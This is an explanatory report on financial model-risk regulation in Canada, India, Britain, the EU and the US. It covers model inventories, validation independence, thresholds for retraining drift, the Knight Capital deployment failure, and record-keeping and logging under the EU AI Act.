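| Origin | In-house | Same | Can the firm see all the code? |
| Version | 4 (8c1f…) | 5 (e27a…) | Which version is running? |
| Deployment date | 12 January 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Since when? |
| Reviewer | M. Okafor, validation | Same | Did the reviewer also build it? |
| Approver | Model risk committee | Same | Who allowed its use? |
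| Dependencies | Uses M-93 (house values); feeds M-160 (loan-loss allowance) | Feeds M-160 only | If it is wrong, what else is wrong? |
| Data sources | Loan accounts, credit bureau, unemployment, house-price index | No house-price index | Could a supplier's error have reached it? |
| Approved uses | Allowance, stress tests | Allowance only | Is anyone using it for something else? |
| Limitations | Few self-employed borrowers in the data | Also blind to falling house prices | When should nobody rely on it? |
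| Latest review | 18 December 2025 | 30 October 2026 | Did the review come before deployment? |
| Monitoring status | Within limits | Within limits, monthly check on regional prices added | Is it still working? |
| Next review | December 2026 | April 2027 | Is a review overdue? |

Dropping one predictor changes ten of the 17 fields. It also changes the entry for M-93, which no longer feeds this model.

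The new entry for approved uses depends on the reviewer's findings. On the day of the change, version 4 forecast that 0.60% of mortgages would be late and version 5 forecast 0.59%, a difference of 15 mortgages. The reviewer then ran both versions on a scenario in which house prices fall by a fifth. Version 4 predicted that 1.9% would be late, or 2,850 mortgages, and version 5 predicted 1.1%, or 1,650. The new version was adequate for the current allowance, with monitoring, but not for a stress test of falling prices.

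None of these forecasts is in the inventory. The characters after the version number are the start of the hash that identifies the version record, so an examiner who wants to rerun a forecast knows which files to request. "Version 5" alone would meet E-23, which calls only for a version.

The appendix also has no field for the forecast's users or what they do with it, so the firm has to collect that information separately before it can compare actual use with approved use. Because a role can belong to a whole unit, a firm could enter "credit analytics" as both developer and reviewer. Naming individuals, as in the example, makes an overlap visible.

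### Why the entry has to be current, controlled and kept

OSFI wants the inventory to be accurate, "evergreen" and under robust controls. If the credit bureau announces that it sent out faulty scores in October, the lender can search the data-source field for every affected model. But the search will miss any model that began using the scores in September if nobody has updated its entry.

Several inventory fields determine how closely reviewers examine a model. A developer who could change the risk rating from high to low, or move the next review from April to December, could avoid scrutiny without changing the model. The model-risk team should therefore make any edits to these fields, and the software should log them.

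The guideline also calls for firms to keep retired models in the inventory for a period they consider reasonable. A mortgage can last 20 years longer than the model used to approve it, and a borrower may complain long after the bank has replaced that model. The guideline doesn't say whether a superseded version of a live model counts as retired. If a lender overwrites version 4's entry with version 5's, the inventory will no longer show which version produced September's forecast. The lender should instead close the old entry with an end date and open a new one.

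### What India added in December 2026

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), India's central bank and banking supervisor, issued its guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the RBI firmly expects a lender to have its board's risk management committee approve every high-risk model, to review its models' risk tiers at least once a year, and to arrange independent validation even of models that a vendor has already certified. The guidance applies to almost every kind of lender, from foreign banks to rural co-operatives.

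The Reserve Bank of India's June consultation draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), covers inventories and change records in much more detail. The RBI may have changed some of these details in the final version.

| | Canada: E-23 | India: June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer is independent of | Development | Development, ownership and use |
| Inventory covers | Models with more than negligible risk, including retired ones | All models, including those in development and retired ones |
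| Retired models stay for | A period the firm considers reasonable | At least ten years |
| Minimum fields include version, deployment date and data sources | Yes | No |
| Record of changes | Change control, with no explicit call for a log | A log of changes, versions and approvals |
| Models approved with weaknesses | Safeguards or a justification | Deadlines for fixing them, and closer monitoring by the board committee |

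India's draft defines independence better than Canada's guideline does, because it bars a model's users from validating it. A trading desk that wants a lower risk figure is a user, so nobody on the desk could validate the model, even if they had no part in building it.

The draft is also stricter about changes. A firm should assess and document the effect of any change before making it, and should be able to reverse a change that goes wrong. It should define which changes are material, and a model with a material change must go back for validation and approval. If a model updates itself, the firm should decide in advance what it may change automatically. But the draft's minimum inventory doesn't include the model version, so a supervisor might have to search the log to find out which version is running. A firm in either country could sensibly combine Canada's inventory fields with India's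 log.

Canada and India also count more spreadsheets as models than the United States now does. OSFI deliberately kept its definition of a model broad. In the Indian draft, for example, a loan-pricing calculator in a spreadsheet counts as a model if the lender uses it to set interest rates. The American guidance excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and describes model inventories only as common industry practice.

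Approval by a board committee has obvious appeal after the London Whale losses. Directors are further from the business than any other potential approver, and a director who read that a spreadsheet was "error prone" might have asked when someone would fix it. But directors have little time. If a bank has 55 high-risk models and each changes materially twice a year, the committee has to approve 110 changes a year. With four meetings a year and ten minutes per change, approvals would take more than four and a half hours of each meeting. The bank itself sets the threshold for a material change, so a crowded agenda gives it a reason to set that threshold too high.

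The annual review of risk tiers takes less work and is probably more useful than it sounds. A forecast that began as a guide for the marketing department may become an input to loan prices with no change to its code, and a review triggered only by model changes would miss this.

Validating a vendor's model is harder. ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models* reports a 2025 survey in which only 38% of respondents rated their vendors' technical descriptions as moderately good or better. Under the Indian draft, contracts should give the lender enough documentation to validate the model, and give both the lender and its supervisor audit rights. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a rural co-operative bank has little leverage over a global software company. OSFI made no allowance for unwilling vendors either, though it lets firms use an unvalidated model for limited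 purposes under an exceptions policy.

### How complete are inventories?

Many banks know that their model inventories have gaps. In Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), a survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, three quarters of respondents included at least 75% of their models in the inventory, and 86% included at least half. The other 14% either omitted more than half of their models or didn't know the share.

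These figures are probably optimistic. A bank can only count the models it knows about, so undiscovered models are missing from both the inventory and the total used to calculate its coverage. Most respondents also ran model risk or validation, so they were assessing their own work.

Deloitte found that banks most often include the models behind regulatory capital and financial accounts in their model-risk framework, and more often leave out those used in marketing, human resources and cyber security. This pattern may somewhat reassure an examiner worried about the loan-loss allowance, but it is less reassuring for a customer rejected by an unlisted model.

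A model inventory can be incomplete. In PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025), a survey of 65 financial institutions, more than 95% had an inventory, but only 80% included models from outside vendors.

An auditor can estimate how many models are missing from the inventory by doing a second search without using it, for example by tracing figures in management reports back to the calculations that produced them. Suppose this search finds 120 models, 90 of which are among the 300 in the inventory. The inventory seems to contain 90 ÷ 120 = 75% of the bank's models, which implies a total of about 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400. Both searches would miss a private spreadsheet that feeds no report, so the true share is probably lower.

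### What completeness costs

According to Deloitte, small banks had an average of 58 models in their inventories with 30 fields for each, while large banks had 365 models with 63 fields. These averages exclude the largest inventories, such as one with 3,774 models. Multiplying these averages gives about 1,700 entries at a small bank and 23,000 at a large one. Checking each entry for five minutes a year would take about 145 hours at the small bank and 1,900 at the large one, roughly a full-time job. The large bank would need only about 520 hours with E-23's 17 fields, so a bank that adds more should be sure that somebody uses them.

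A bank with more than €100 billion in assets, Deloitte's threshold for a large bank, can afford these sums, but staff time is still scarce. Nearly half of the institutions in PwC's survey had three or fewer people working on model risk, and some had none. Risk.net's *Model Risk* benchmarking (2026), a study of 44 banks, found that model-risk teams were getting more AI work without more resources.

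The system that releases a model can automatically copy its version, deployment date and data sources into the inventory, so people can spend their time on the fields that need judgement, such as limitations and approved uses. In Deloitte's survey, however, 24% of banks still managed model risk in Excel. Crisil's *Model governance and inventory management under E-23* describes hand-kept inventories with inconsistent data, late updates and "shadow" models that nobody registered. Crisil sells help with these problems, but its description is plausible.

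Under the Indian draft, nobody may use a model until it is in the inventory, which is the simplest way to keep the inventory complete. A bank can enforce this automatically in its production systems by having the release program reject any model without a valid inventory ID. The rule is much harder to enforce for spreadsheets on analysts' laptops. For those, the bank could refuse any figure for its accounts, prices or risk limits unless the person submitting it names the model that produced it.

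## British and European bank rules: when a retrained model counts as a changed model

A release program that checks for an inventory ID will accept a retrained model, because retraining doesn't change the ID. If the bank retrains every month, the version in use is never quite the one a validator examined. Validators can't review every version, but if they review none, the bank relies on a model that nobody has checked. British supervisors expect each bank to decide how much a model can change before it needs another review. The European Union sets numerical thresholds, but only for models that determine how much capital a bank needs.

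### How small retrainings add up

Suppose a lender's validated model predicts that 2.00% of borrowers will default. Each monthly retraining raises the estimate by 1% of its previous value, so the first raises it to 2.02%. The lender's policy is to send a new version to the validators if its estimate differs from the previous version's by more than 5%.

| Retraining | Predicted default rate | Change from previous version | Change from validated version |
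|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.02% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 4th | 2.08% | 1% | 4.1% |
| 5th | 2.10% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 12th | 2.25% | 1% | 12.7% |

Under this policy, no version goes to the validators, although the estimate has risen by 1.01¹² − 1 = 12.7% in a year. On £10 billion of loans, the last version predicts about £25 million more in defaults than the validated one. The lender should compare each version with the validated one, as with a developer's series of small edits. The fifth retraining would then trigger a review.

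The lender has to compare each version with one old enough to show the accumulated change. If it compared each version with the one from three months earlier, it would only ever see a change of 3.0%. The starting point should also stay fixed until a validator has reviewed a newer version. If it moves forward automatically every January, the estimate can keep drifting for years.

The lender should run both versions of the model on the same borrowers. Otherwise it can't tell whether the estimate rose because of the new parameters or because the lender has been lending to riskier people.

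An average can also hide drift. Suppose all borrowers start with a predicted default rate of 2%, and the retrainings raise the estimate by 1% a month for half of them and lower it by 1% a month for the other half. After a year, the two groups' rates are 2.25% and 1.77%. The average is 2.01%, so even a cumulative test on the average would show almost no change, while some borrowers may be paying noticeably more for their loans. The lender should run the test on groups of borrowers as well as on the total.

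A cumulative test can only show the lender when to ask a validator, because it will sometimes raise false alarms. If the monthly changes are random, with a standard deviation of 1%, their total after a year has a standard deviation of √12 × 1%, or about 3.5%. The estimate then has a 15% chance of ending the year more than 5% from where it started. A large drift may also be correct, because borrowers can become more likely to default.

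### Britain's SS1/23

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. It took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to British banks, building societies and some investment firms if they have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Those firms should apply it to all their models, including those unrelated to capital. Unlike Canada's guideline, it excludes insurers and the local branches of foreign banks.

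The inventory should cover models in use, in development and retired. It should also compare each model's intended use with its actual use, a comparison missing from the Canadian fields. But the listed contents don't include a version or deployment date, so most of a model's entry could stay the same all year while its parameters changed twelve times. One item that should change is the "operating boundaries", the range of data from which the model learned its parameters, since each retraining can move that range. For example, a model trained on years when unemployment stayed between 4% and 6% is less reliable at 9%.

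SS1/23 is stricter about independence than the current American or Canadian guidance. Validators should take no part in development and have no stake in whether the firm approves the model. The PRA expects firms to show that validators have separate reporting lines from both developers and owners. Documentation should let an outside expert replicate the parameter estimates and results, whereas the 2011 American guidance called only for enough detail for an outsider to understand the model. A bank that retrains a model monthly would find the British standard hard to meet without a version record for each month.

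The PRA's passage on retraining covers "dynamic" models, which adapt or recalibrate without someone deciding on each change. These include models that automatically recalculate their parameters or hyperparameters. A firm should test any material change in such a model, including one that builds up over time, and compare the output from before and after the change with actual outcomes.

During the consultation, some firms objected that automatically rerunning performance tests would take too much computing power and might be impractical for trading algorithms and other pricing models. The PRA's response, *PS6/23* (2023), merged the passage on dynamic models into the one on model changes but kept the substance. The PRA was concerned that many immaterial recalibrations could add up to an untested material change.

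The PRA did not specify a threshold or a period. A single number is unlikely to suit both a mortgage model and a trading algorithm, but without one, a firm that wants few reviews can choose a short period and a high threshold, and a supervisor can challenge that choice only after noticing it.

In October 2025, the PRA discussed AI with 21 firms at two meetings. According to its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), firms often said that the frequency of monitoring depended on a model's risk tier, but their policies mostly contained no quantitative limits. The slides recommend tracking the running total of immaterial changes and warn that checking a dynamic model every six months may not be often enough.

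Whether six months is too long between checks depends on how often the model changes. A model that moves by 1% a month drifts by 6.2% in six months, so a lender with a 5% limit would discover the breach about a month late. A model that recalibrates every trading day and moves by 0.1% each time drifts by 13.3% over 125 trading days, or about six months. The lender can have a program compare such a model with its validated version every night instead of waiting for a scheduled check.

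The slides also describe a common shortcut, in which validators rank a model's predictors by importance using methods such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The PRA warns that these rankings can be misleading when predictors are correlated, as they usually are in large datasets. A predictor could therefore fall from second to sixth place after retraining even though the model's behaviour had hardly changed, so comparing the forecasts themselves is safer.

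If a dynamic model deteriorates suddenly, the firm may have little time to repair it. The PRA suggests approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a switch that turns off the live model. A stored copy of the last validated version would be an obvious fallback.

In August 2026, a notice in the PRA's online rulebook said that *SS1/23* had been updated but that the new version wasn't yet on the page. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), a marked-up text from April, changes one paragraph. It adds that the expectations in SS1/23 are not conditions for getting a capital model approved, and it still gives newly approved firms 12 months to comply. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing policy. Firms with approved capital models now also assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of an older document. The passages on validation,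 inventories and retraining are the same as in 2023.

More detailed British rules for AI don't seem imminent. Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the finance minister in *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor* that most firms at a separate set of AI meetings saw no need for them yet. But those firms would have had to follow any new rules, so they were unlikely to ask for them.

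### Which changes need permission in the EU

Many large European banks use the internal ratings-based approach. The bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did, and a formula set in law turns these estimates into risk-weighted assets. Lower estimates reduce the capital the bank needs, so it has a financial reason to prefer a model that predicts few defaults.

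Delegated Regulation 529/2014 divides changes to these models into three groups. Material changes need the supervisor's permission. The bank must notify the supervisor of some other changes at least two months before using the new version, which gives the supervisor time to object and reclassify them as material. The bank reports the rest afterwards.

The numerical thresholds count only falls in risk-weighted assets:

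- A change needs permission if it lowers the risk-weighted assets of the loans the model covers by at least 15%, or those of the whole banking group by at least 1.5%.
- A change needs two months' notice if it lowers the figure for the model's own loans by at least 5%.

The 1.5% test is stricter for models that account for more than a tenth of the group's risk-weighted assets. For example, if a model accounts for a fifth, a 7.5% fall in its figure lowers the group's total by 1.5%. The 15% test is stricter for models that account for less than a tenth.

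The 2014 regulation also lists kinds of change that need permission whatever their effect. On 30 March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, sent the European Commission a proposal to shorten that list. The proposal, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), keeps the three thresholds above. Once the Commission adopts it, it becomes law twenty days after publication in the EU's Official Journal. The 2014 list applies until then.

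| Change to a capital model | What the draft requires, if no threshold is breached |
|---|---|
| Replacing a simple regression with a random forest or neural network | Permission |
| Substantially changing how the model ranks borrowers | Permission |
| Adding or dropping a predictor, with little effect on the ranking | Two months' notice |
| Retraining once a year on the latest data | Notification afterwards |
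| Retraining with data beyond that yearly update | Two months' notice |
| Removing a validation test or making it easier to pass | Two months' notice |
| Making a validation test stricter | Notification afterwards |

The second row would apply to the lender whose retrainings raised estimates for half of its borrowers and lowered them for the rest, if the reordering were large enough. But each bank defines how much reordering is "fundamental". The EBA wants the bank's independent reviewers or validators to check how it classifies each change, and if in doubt, the bank must choose the stricter group.

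### Is retraining a change?

The 2014 regulation is ambiguous about retraining. Its preamble excludes the "on-going alignment of the models to the calculation dataset used", provided the bank follows methods the supervisor has approved. A bank could read this as permission to rerun an approved training program as often as it liked.

The EBA rejects that reading. A bank changes its model when it uses new data to recalculate the parameters, even if the method stays the same. Feeding this month's account balances into a model with fixed parameters to rate current borrowers doesn't count as a change. This is the right distinction for version control, because the trained parameters are part of the version.

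The thresholds would still miss the lender in the first example. They count only falls in risk-weighted assets, and the lender's estimated default rate rose by 12.7%, which would normally increase those assets. Counting only falls makes sense for a rule meant to keep capital from falling too low. But a bank may use the same estimates to set loan prices or decide who gets a loan, and there an unjustified rise can do as much harm as a fall. The bank's own cumulative test should therefore cover changes in both directions.

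Suppose instead that each retraining lowers the estimated default rate by 1%. After twelve retrainings, the estimate has fallen by 11.4%, from 2.00% to 1.77%. Under the EU's formula for ordinary mortgages, risk-weighted assets fall by less, about 7.2%. Each retraining lowers them by only about 0.6%, far below any threshold, but the cumulative fall passes the 5% threshold at the ninth retraining and reaches the 15% threshold after a little more than two years.

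Under the draft, a bank may not split one material change into smaller ones, and it must assess modifications "of the same nature" together. It is less clear that this covers monthly retrainings. In the EBA's example, a bank applies a new method first to some kinds of collateral and later to others, which is plainly one change in stages. A bank could argue that each retraining responds to different data and is a separate change. As an exception, a bank may test each stage of a change separately if the change takes more than a year to introduce and the bank notifies the supervisor of a plan.

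A separate rule makes this loophole less useful. Re-estimating a model beyond the yearly update needs two months' notice, however small the effect. On the most natural reading, a bank that retrains monthly would have to notify the supervisor of nearly every version and then wait. A version trained at the end of January could go live at the end of March at the earliest, and the bank would have trained two newer versions by then.

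Banks complained during the consultation that such treatment might deter them from using machine learning. The EBA replied that credit risk isn't supposed to change often, unlike market risk, so the parameters should generally be stable. A bank that updates a machine-learning model frequently should analyse why it needs to. A break in the economy or in the bank's own processes could be a good reason.

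This is a sensible answer for capital models, because a mortgage can last for decades and a bank seldom learns much about the next downturn from one more month of repayments. It would be a poor rule for card-fraud models, because criminals change their methods within weeks, but those models don't set capital in this way. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025) reports that market-risk models come under separate rules, adopted in July 2025, which also divide changes into those that need approval and those that need notification. Other laws govern records of changes to trading software.

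The draft has a more serious gap when one change affects several models, because the bank tests each model separately. Suppose ten models each account for a tenth of a group's risk-weighted assets, and a single change lowers each model's figure by 14%. Each model stays under the 15% threshold and lowers the group's total by only 1.4%, so the group's risk-weighted assets fall by 14% without breaching either threshold for permission. The bank would still have to give two months' notice for each model, so a supervisor who added up the ten notifications could object. The EBA chose separate tests because they are simpler for banks, but also testing the combined effect would take little extra work, since the bank has to calculate all ten effects anyway.

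### The European Central Bank and independent validators

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and decides whether they may use their own capital models. In July 2025 it published a revised guide to how it interprets the rules, with a new section on machine learning. The ECB (2025) presents the section as a clarification, which banks had asked for, according to its question-and-answer page. A June 2026 update kept the section, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a note by the consultancy Management Solutions.

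Management Solutions' *ECB Guide to Internal Models (EGIM)* summarises the guide's expectations for validators as a three-year validation cycle and independence from the credit risk control unit, the department responsible for a bank's rating models. Senior managers should approve and review changes. A bank that retrains a model monthly would produce 36 versions in three years. If each version raised the model's estimates by 1%, they would rise by 43% in total, so the bank needs to test the cumulative change between full validations.

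Under the EBA's draft, a bank must give two months' notice before it moves its validation unit or changes the unit's responsibilities, because this could weaken the unit's ability to object. A bank therefore couldn't, without notice, make its validators report to the head of lending shortly before asking them to approve a new model.

### Approval thresholds and slow improvements

The case for requiring permission is that a bank gains when its model predicts less risk, and the people who would have to stop it work for the bank. A rule like the EU's would have required an outsider's consent for JPMorgan's 2012 loss model if it had applied to internal risk limits. The outsider would still have had to examine the model closely, which JPMorgan's regulator didn't do.

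Banks complain that they keep using models they know to be worse because permission to change them takes so long. Respondents told the EBA that permission had in some cases taken several years for banks under ECB supervision. Thiele, in *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*, puts the usual wait at 12 to 18 months or more. He writes for a consultancy that advises banks on these changes, and neither source gives an average or the share of the time that banks spent preparing. But the EBA acknowledges that the number of material changes has strained supervisors and caused "undue delays", including in repairing known deficiencies.

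The delays can even reduce safety. Suppose a bank wants to replace a regression with boosted trees that predict 10% more defaults. The new model would probably increase the bank's capital requirement, but the bank still needs permission because the type of model has changed. Until it gets permission, its official figures come from the model that predicts fewer defaults. The bank can hold extra capital voluntarily, but it has little incentive to. Banks also asked the EBA to require only notification when a supervisor had ordered the change. The EBA refused, so a bank may still need permission in that case.

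The EBA estimated that relying only on the numerical thresholds would have cut the number of material changes over the previous three years by about 70%, and decided that this was too large a cut. A change in how a model ranks borrowers may have little effect on today's total but a large one in a recession. Similarly, when the hypothetical Canadian lender dropped house prices from its mortgage model, the old and new versions disagreed only when prices fell.

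The EBA's compromise still requires permission for fundamental changes and for large falls in risk-weighted assets, but moves much of the rest to two months' notice. This should help banks that make ordinary repairs, and the EBA says the ECB is also simplifying its own approval process. It is hard to predict how much time this will save, because the EBA tested its new list on investigations from 2022 to 2024, when many banks were rebuilding their models to meet new standards. The EBA acknowledges that future changes may be different.

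Supervisors will also receive more notifications, each with a two-month deadline. If they are too busy to read them, the notifications will work no better than Two Sigma's tickets. A bank can make its notifications easier to read by including the cumulative change since the last approved version as well as the effect of the latest step. The draft doesn't explicitly require the cumulative figure, but a bank that keeps the approved version can calculate it in a single run.

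## Trading, record-keeping and AI law: what change records and logs must contain

A firm can approve a sound new version and still lose money by installing it badly. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician copied new software to only seven of its eight servers. Bank supervisors' rules deal mostly with whether a firm should use a new version. Laws on trading, record-keeping and AI also govern how firms release it and what they must be able to prove afterwards.

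### One server out of eight

Knight's execution software, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It didn't forecast anything, but firms install forecasting models on servers in much the same way.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, Knight had updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

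Starting on 27 July 2012, a technician installed the new code in stages but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August the other seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders after the customer orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

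The new code seems to have been sound, since it worked on seven servers, and a colleague who reviewed it line by line could reasonably have approved it. The mistake happened later, during installation, which is why release needs its own check by someone other than the person who installed the code. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have averted the event. A program could also have hashed the files on all eight servers and reported that one didn't match.

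Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power Peg too. The previous version was safe only as long as no order arrived with the flag set, so going back to it did harm here, though it is normally a sensible precaution. A list of the version on each server would have pointed staff to the eighth one. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent employees 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

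The same slip could go unnoticed for much longer in a forecast. Suppose a lender spreads its borrowers evenly over eight servers and installs a new model that predicts a default rate of 2.40%, where the old one predicted 2.00%. If one server keeps the old model, the lender's overall forecast is (7 × 2.40 + 2.00) ÷ 8 = 2.35%. That figure would not look strange to anyone, even though an eighth of the borrowers have forecasts from a model the lender thinks it has retired.

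Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

### Four facts about a material change

European law now covers this kind of release in some detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. Before such a firm releases an algorithm that leads to the execution of orders, it must:

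- test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems;
- get authorisation from a person whom senior managers have designated, as it must for any substantial update;
- set limits on the number of instruments and trading venues, on the price, value and number of orders, and on the size of positions.

A designated person must also review any material change to the live systems beforehand, in more depth if the change is bigger. The firm's records must allow it to determine who made the change and when, who approved it, and what its nature was.

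The rule on separate test environments addresses another of Knight's mistakes. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster drill, one of its desks kept using the test data and quoted prices from it on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million.

The four facts are a good minimum, but they leave gaps. The firm must name who made the change and who approved it, but the article doesn't say they have to be different people. An auditor can at least question a record that shows the same name twice. The "nature" of a change could be as vague as the text on one of Two Sigma's tickets, so a firm should record the old and new values. The list also leaves out where the firm installed the change, so Knight could have recorded all four facts truthfully and still have missed the eighth server.

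The article covers changes to "software". The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, makes it harder for a firm in Two Sigma's position to argue that a number in a database isn't software. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or the firm's compliance, with examples that include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing a data feed. ESMA also warns, as the PRA did for British banks, that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. The briefing isn't binding, but national supervisors can use it in inspections.

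Whether these rules cover a forecast depends on how it is used. If a model only shows a trader its prediction that a share will rise, and the trader then places the order by hand, ESMA doesn't count this as algorithmic trading. It does if a program uses the prediction in setting an order's price, timing or size, even when a person has to approve each order. A fund could therefore bring an old forecast under the regulation by connecting it to an order system, without changing the model. An inventory of each model's dependencies would show when this happens.

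### How well trading firms comply

Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British markets, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had complete inventories of their algorithms, documented release procedures and a clear definition of a material change. Some went further than the law requires and had a senior manager approve every change, however small. Some also checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which any firm with a materiality threshold could do.

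The weaknesses were mostly in the paperwork and in who was responsible for it. Some firms had out-of-date policies or hadn't written down what counted as a material change. Some gave their boards no information about releases. Poorly defined procedures for testing algorithms against an exchange's systems sometimes led to poor records of the tests. Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulations, and some didn't understand the vendors' development process well. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge anyone.

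The FCA thought firms had improved since its 2018 review. It mostly writes "some" and "most" without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how common each fault was. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a later reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that it had used attestations, a formal way of holding a firm to promised improvements, with two of the firms. Ten firms are too few to describe the industry, but these are specialists whose whole business depends on algorithms, so a lender with a few models and a small technology department may well keep worse records.

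### Unalterable storage or a complete trail

In the United States, rule 17a-4 under the Securities Exchange Act governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. Until the SEC amended it in 2022, a firm that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Firms may now choose between that and a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail has to include:

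- every modification or deletion of a record or part of one;
- the date and time at which anyone created, modified or deleted it;
- the identity of the person who did so, where applicable;
- whatever else the firm needs to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

Suppose a broker has to preserve a settings file that contains k = 2, and an analyst changes k to 3. With unalterable storage, the analyst saves a new file and the old one remains. With an audit trail, the analyst may edit the original file, but the system must record who changed it and when, and be able to restore k = 2. The audit trail is close to ordinary version control and is more convenient for files that change every day. However, it depends on software that nobody can switch off, whereas a disk that can't be rewritten is protected by its design.

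Rule 17a-4 deals with records that firms already have to keep, and it doesn't explicitly require them to log changes to a model. An email in which a manager approves a new parameter is probably a business communication, which the broker must preserve, but the parameter itself, stored in a research database, may not be a required record. The rule doesn't apply to investment advisers, such as the Two Sigma companies that the SEC fined. Advisers have their own record-keeping rule.

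Storing a document on an unalterable disk doesn't correct what the document leaves out. The market access rule required Knight to preserve a written description of its risk controls in line with rule 17a-4. For months, that description left out whole trading desks, and staff had to spend a lot of time correcting it before they could review any controls.

### Which forecasts the AI Act treats as high-risk

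The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In finance, these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

Most forecasts in finance therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk group. Neither a nowcast of GDP nor a forecast of share prices assesses a person. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading isn't currently a high-risk use, but notes that the list of such uses is reviewed every year. Scoring a company for a loan isn't on the list either. The Act's preamble says that models for calculating banks' capital requirements shouldn't count as high-risk, so supervisors' approval of changes to those models remains a separate matter.

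Whether a model counts as high-risk can depend on how it is used. Lin and Wang's boosted trees predict whether each cardholder will default. A bank that used them to decide on card applications would have a high-risk system. If it only added up the predictions to estimate next year's losses, it probably wouldn't. The trained parameters could be identical in both cases, so a bank needs to record each use of a version as well as the version itself.

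Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify possible risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, detect substantial modifications to the system, and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, roughly the developer, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit score is both a provider and a deployer. Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period.

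If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution keeps these logs as part of the records it maintains under that law. A bank can therefore use one archive with one set of access rules, while a shop that offers credit might have to build a new one.

These logs mainly cover a system in use, and none of the three articles requires the name of the person who approved a new hyperparameter. The Act separately requires technical documentation that describes relevant changes to the system over its lifetime, so a bank that only installed an automatic event log would be missing that history.

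Many existing logs would also need different contents. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for privacy, fairness, security or explanation. They found that developers don't normally log information such as whether a model treats two groups of people equally. Projects with less interest in these matters probably don't log it either, although banks' private systems may differ from public projects. A credit-scoring log containing only accuracy figures might not help anyone notice discrimination.

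The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the three logging articles without changing them. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The preamble to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

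As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most systems already in use before the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that wants to rely on this exemption will have to show what its credit model looked like on the starting date and every change since, so it should begin keeping change records before then.

### How long to keep the records

| Record | Minimum period |
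|---|---|
| EU: orders from high-frequency trading | Five years from the order |
| EU: material changes to trading software | None in Regulation 2017/589 |
| US broker-dealers: ledgers and daily trading records | Six years |
| US broker-dealers: order tickets and business communications | Three years |
| US broker-dealers: description of market-access controls | Until three years after it goes out of use |
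| AI Act: automatic logs | Six months |
| AI Act: technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |

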